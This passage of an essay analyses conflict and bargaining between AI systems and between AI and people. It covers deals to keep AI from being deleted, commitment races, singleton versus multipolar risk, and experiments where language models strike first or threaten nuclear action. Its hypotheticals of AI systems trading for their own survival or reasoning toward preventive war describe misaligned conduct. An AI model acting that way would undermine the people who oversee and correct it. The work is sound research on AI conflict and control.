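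Weak systems therefore need less trust to accept a deal, but they also have less reason to trust, because they can't punish people for breaking the deal. A promise not to delete an AI is especially doubtful, since people would gain by breaking it. Salib and Goldstein expect trade deals to be more credible, because people would lose future gains if they stopped honoring contracts. But a contract not to start a war would be worthless, because the winner could destroy the courts.

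One recommendation is to grant AI systems rights before they become dangerous. People could still exploit the systems at little risk then, so giving up some of that advantage would help show that they intended to cooperate. Starting early would also give people time to build a record of keeping small promises. However, an AI that often suspects it is being tested may mistake a real offer for another test. Developers could make their offers more believable by never using false promises of payment in tests, but this would limit how they could study the AI's behavior.

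People would also have to trust the AI. In a civil war, an outside power can sometimes hold both sides to an agreement, but here the courts and police belong to people, who are one of the sides. These institutions could enforce an AI's promises while people were dominant. If the AI became much stronger, it would keep its promises only if it still gained from doing so or if its goals included keeping them.

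## AI systems facing one another

An AI that makes a deal with people has to rely on courts and police that people control. Two AI systems might also be able to build trust by reading the programs that determine each other's behavior. This could largely remove private information and commitment problems, two of the main reasons why near-equals might fight more.

### Programs that read each other

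*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes two agents, Alice and Bob, who want the same resource, such as computing power. Each commits to a program, which is a procedure for deciding what to demand and what to do if the demands are incompatible. A program can take the other agent's program into account, an idea from Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 work on games between programs.

In one example, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would give in. Otherwise it accepts no less than half, and it fights if they disagree. It gets everything from a program that always gives in and half from a copy of itself. If Bob's program insists on 70 percent, the two fight. Bob can learn this in advance by reading Alice's program, so he has good reason to ask for less.

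Binding programs would remove the motive for preventive war. In the earlier example, A attacked because nothing would stop B from cutting A's share once B was stronger. Suppose B could program itself and any successor to leave A 70 percent, and A could check that B had done so. A would then have no reason to attack, and the two would not need a court or an ally to enforce the deal.

Verified disclosure could solve the problem of private information. Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.41 if B is strong and 0.59 if B is weak, and war would lose each side 0.1 of the value at stake. If A mistakes a strong B for a weak one and demands too much, B fights and expects to get 0.49 of that value. If B can prove its strength and the two then split equally the 0.2 that war would have destroyed, B gets 0.59. A strong B therefore has reason to disclose, and A can infer that B is weak if it stays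 silent.

Disclosing an advantage does not prevent a fight if disclosure destroys the advantage. In 1904, for example, Japan's war plan would have lost value if Russia had seen it. Suppose B is strong only because of a plan that A could block if A knew about it. Revealing the plan would reduce B's share to 0.41, so B would rather keep the plan secret and fight. But if A's program could commit to using the information only to calculate a fair division, B could disclose the plan safely and still get 0.59.

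If AI systems can verify each other's strength, uncertainty about it no longer gives near-equals more reason to fight than unequals. But reading a system's code may not reveal how many data centers its owner controls or whether another version is running elsewhere. The link between parity and conflict would weaken only to the extent that the systems could verify such facts too.

*When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022), gives two reasons why very capable systems might still fight. They might fail to avoid a conflict that is against their own interests, even though they could avoid it. Or a conflict that is terrible for people might not be against the systems' interests, for example if they want to harm each other.

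*A high-level model of AI bargaining* is mostly about failures that leave both agents worse off. Conflict is possible in the model even though it assumes no private information and fully credible commitments. Before the two agents, Alice and Bob, know each other's programs, each can make partial commitments, such as never accepting less than half. Each can also prepare, or open and close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments. The model does not assume that they correctly guess what the other will do, so they may lock in demands that add up to more than the whole resource.

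One side can defend itself by closing the channel through which it would see the other's commitments. If Bob expects Alice to give in to any commitment she sees, he gains by committing to a high demand. If Alice shows that she won't look, he no longer gains by doing so. But Bob can close his channel too, and then neither will learn in time that their demands clash.

### Commitment races

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo 2019) describes a commitment race, in which each agent tries to commit before the other does. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, unless the other driver has just done the same, in which case they crash.

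Suppose two agents are equally likely to win a fight over a prize worth 1, and fighting reduces each agent's payoff by 0.3, so each expects a payoff of 0.2 from a fight. Each can either commit to demanding 0.7 or stay flexible.

| | B binds itself | B stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| A binds itself | 0.2 each | A 0.7, B 0.3 |
| A stays flexible | A 0.3, B 0.7 | 0.5 each |

Each AI system does best to bind itself if the other stays flexible, and to stay flexible if the other has already bound itself. If they choose without seeing each other's choice, in one equilibrium each binds itself two thirds of the time. They then clash 44 percent of the time, and each has an expected payoff of about 0.37, compared with 0.5 if both stayed flexible.

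Equal power does not cause the danger here. If A's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the possible deals shift by the same amount, A's payoffs all rise by 0.3 and B's all fall by 0.3. Neither side's incentives change, so they still clash 44 percent of the time.

Two agents are more likely to clash if they become ready to bind themselves at about the same time. Suppose each becomes ready at a random moment within the same ten days, and news of a commitment takes a day to arrive. An agent that hears of the other's commitment before making its own stays flexible, so the two clash only if they bind themselves within a day of each other. The chance of this is 19 percent. It falls to 10 percent if A's ten days start five days before B's, and to zero if they start eleven days before. Two systems of similar ability might learn to make binding commitments at about the same time, so parity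 in capability could make clashes more likely even though parity in fighting strength does not.

Committing earlier helps an agent only if the slower agent is paying attention and can still give in. Kokotajlo stresses that "first" depends on what each agent has learned about the other when it decides, not on clock time. An agent that commits without checking what the other has done can therefore clash with a commitment made long before. A visible lead might also frighten the slower agent into committing sooner, when it understands less.

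Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent systems might not avoid harmful commitments, because they would have to commit early to influence others, perhaps before thinking carefully about which commitments are wise. For example, two AI systems might each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying by different bargaining solutions. If they met years later, they could end up in all-out war. Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, but an AI might be able to make a devastating threat credible just by changing its code. Kokotajlo thinks the problem could be very important but is not certain that it is a big one.

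*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that an agent could resist this pressure by not simulating its rival until after making its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and then claimed only that a small overlap between demands need not lead to disaster.

A reader of *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggested how that might work. Suppose each side has committed to demand 51 percent. Instead of fighting, each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 percent, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 percent. Under the same rule, two demands of 60 percent would leave each side with 20 percent, so both sides would still lose a lot when their demands overlap by a large amount.

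Making clashes less damaging also makes high demands safer. Suppose a clash in the table left each side with 0.35 instead of 0.2. Each side would then do best to bind itself, whatever the other did, and both would get 0.35. That is slightly less than the 0.37 they could expect when a clash left them with 0.2. A remedy therefore has to reduce the damage without encouraging higher demands. Agents might achieve this by first committing to make the same demands they would have made without the remedy.

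### Agents with different ideas of fairness

Two agents can clash even if neither is trying to exploit the other. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) considers companies that train negotiating systems separately and let them interact only after training. The systems may have learned different rules for sharing gains, even if each rule is reasonable.

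The paper's simplest example is a game in which two players get nothing unless they choose the same concert. If both choose Bach, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. Bach is the better choice under a rule that maximizes the total, but Stravinsky is better under a rule that helps the worse-off player. If the payoffs were 3 and 2 for one concert and 2 and 3 for the other, every impartial rule would recommend tossing a fair coin.

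Stastny and colleagues trained agents with two methods designed to produce cooperation, then paired agents that had not trained together. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, the agents usually cooperated. In unequal bargaining games, they did somewhat worse even when both followed the same rule, and much worse when their rules differed.

In one of these games, two players collect coins on a grid. They earn the most in total by always collecting a shared coin together, but this benefits one player more. A rule that also counts equality lets the disadvantaged player sometimes take a coin alone. On a scale where 1 is the best result under either rule, two agents that maximized the total scored 0.82. When one of them was paired with an agent that followed the equality rule, the score was 0.12. When the two players swapped rules, it was 0.92. The 0.12 score probably arose because the disadvantaged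 player took what it considered a fair share and the other punished it for cheating.

Agents that could switch rules did much better. An agent that maximized the total got a score of 0.69 with a partner that could follow either rule. But a flexible agent follows the rule of any partner that doesn't switch, which gives each developer a reason to build an agent that doesn't switch.

These results support the earlier point that equality helps when it leads different fairness rules to the same answer. But agents still have to look for that answer. Stastny and colleagues note that one of their learning methods would fail to coordinate even in the symmetric version of the concert game. The players' possible gains also have to be symmetric, which equal fighting strength does not guarantee.

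### One dominant system or several

One way to avoid failed agreements between rival systems is to have a single authority with no rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level a *singleton*. That agency could be an AI, a world government or a coalition that acts as one. It could prevent wars and arms races among everyone below it and enforce their agreements, as a state does for its citizens. It would also have no rival to race against in making commitments. Supporters can point out that giving every AI good values would not be enough to prevent conflict, since two well-meaning systems could still bind themselves to incompatible demands.

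The opposing view is that a dominant system with bad goals would face no resistance. *The polarity problem draft* argues that scenarios with several artificial general intelligences tend to be safer than scenarios with one, if the systems seek power and improve themselves whenever they can. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues from examples in nature that powerful agents with conflicting goals overwhelmingly help, avoid or ignore each other. This is some evidence that conflicting goals need not lead to war, but the species alive today are those that survived earlier competition. They also had a long time to adapt to each other, which AI systems may not have.

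Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter each other by threatening sabotage. Their proposal relies on a balance of power because it is meant to stop any state from gaining a decisive lead. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, warns that dominant agents may exploit weaker ones, manipulate information and concentrate power. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* mentions an intermediate possibility, in which rival systems bargain over the goals of a successor that they train together. The successor could be a singleton that serves both sides, and each side's prior power would affect how much weight its goals received.

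Much of the disagreement is about whether a dominant system with bad goals is a larger risk than conflict between balanced systems. Suppose each system has a 10 percent chance of having catastrophic goals, and one good system is enough to protect people from a bad one. A single dominant system then carries a 10 percent risk. If two balanced systems have independent flaws, both are bad only 1 percent of the time, so having two is safer if the risk of a catastrophic conflict between them is below 9 percent. But developers often use similar methods, so their systems can share flaws. If both systems are bad 8 percent of the time, a conflict risk of 2 percent cancels the advantage. The case for balance is therefore strongest when the systems are different enough not to fail together but can still make reliable agreements.

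### Experiments with language models

Current language models rarely fail to agree when they bargain over a contract. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained over a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew how much demand there was. They had up to ten rounds, and both got nothing if they failed to agree.

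In the main experiment, models bargained with copies of themselves and agreed 98.9 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the weaker GPT-5-mini agreed in all 480 of their negotiations, and the best models from different companies agreed in all 1,440 of theirs. A difference in ability affected only the terms. The buyer got 35 percent of the gains when GPT-5-mini bought from GPT-5.2, and 52 percent when they swapped roles. These results fit the baseline model, but neither side could attack the other, so the experiment does not test whether parity leads to fights.

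Delay was more common than failure. The models took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical solution. They also split the gains more evenly than in theory, as people do. A very impatient buyer received 40 percent of the gains, compared with 13 percent in theory.

Other experiments suggest that models make poor use of their advantages. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied each side's alternatives and time pressure in price negotiations. Weak sellers still opened with extremely high prices, and models tended to concede more when they were strong and less when they were weak. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), models given information about the other side's preferences understood it well but did not reliably get better deals, and opening offers largely determined the result. If such agents negotiated for parties that could also fight, the terms might not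 match the parties' strength, and in Powell's model that mismatch makes war possible.

Unequal power did much more harm when models had to share a resource. In Borah's experiment, four copies of a model drew from a pool worth 120 dollars. Whatever they left doubled after each round, up to the original amount, so together they could take 60 dollars a round indefinitely. In some versions, one agent moved last, after seeing what the others had taken. That agent was either a "boss", which could take no more than anyone else, or a "king", which could take everything left.

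| Version | Runs in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds, averaged over six models |
|---|---|
| Four equals | 90% |
| One boss | 47% |
| One king | 23% |
| One king who could also lie about the pool's size | 13% |

The boss version is the most informative about power because it changed only the roles and the order of moves, and agents could take as much as in the equal version. But results varied widely between models. The pool always survived with GPT-4o as boss or as an honest king, and never with GPT-4o-mini in either role. The weaker agents also could not punish the dominant one except by taking more, so the experiment shows what dominance can do with little to check it. Each model had only five runs per version.

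Evenly matched AI agents often attacked each other in a game that rewarded striking first. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models play 320 games in which each agent repeatedly chose whether to attack. An agent did best if it attacked while the other did nothing, and worst if it did nothing and was attacked. With two agents, 65 percent of games ended in an attack, nearly always in the first period. That fell to 42.5 percent when the agents could send each other messages, even though the messages were not binding. When the agents knew the game would last exactly ten periods, every game ended in an attack.

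With three agents, the figure was 81 percent. Chupilkin relates this to the theory that a world with more great powers is less stable, but the presence of one more potential attacker could explain most of the increase. If two identical agents acting independently produce an attack 65 percent of the time, three will produce one 79 percent of the time, even though each agent is no more likely to attack. None of the games gave one agent more power than another, so they do not show whether equality caused the attacks.

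Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, gave models unequal forces in 21 simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival states, one with better technology and the other with a stronger conventional army. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. After one side took a nuclear-level action, such as a threat or a strike, its opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

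Superior weapons did not ensure victory. GPT-5.2 had stronger nuclear forces than the other models but lost all four of its games without a deadline, because its opponents learned that it was unlikely to use them. In games with a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won six of eight. Games between models of equal ability varied in length. One between two copies of Claude ended after seven turns, while one between two copies of GPT-5.2 lasted forty. The simulation always declared a winner, which gave the models less reason to compromise than real governments would have.

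In the scenarios where one state was overtaking the other, models often produced arguments for acting before the balance shifted, as theories of preventive war predict. The models may have learned this reasoning from books about those theories, so their arguments are weak evidence that AI systems with goals of their own would reach the same conclusion.

Two systems with equal scores on capability tests would not necessarily have even odds in a conflict. One could be better at hacking and the other at biology, or one could have far more computers. If strength were proportional to the number of copies running, and each side's chance of winning equaled its share of total strength, a system with ten times as many copies as an equally capable rival would win about 91 percent of the time.

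Bargaining power can also differ between models of similar ability. In Liang and Xu's experiment, Alibaba's best model was very capable but got only 27 percent of the gains when it sold to the best models from other companies. The split depended much more on how patient the researchers told each agent to be than on how capable the model was. A capability score doesn't measure how soon a system could make a binding commitment or whether a rival could verify it, and either could decide who gives way.
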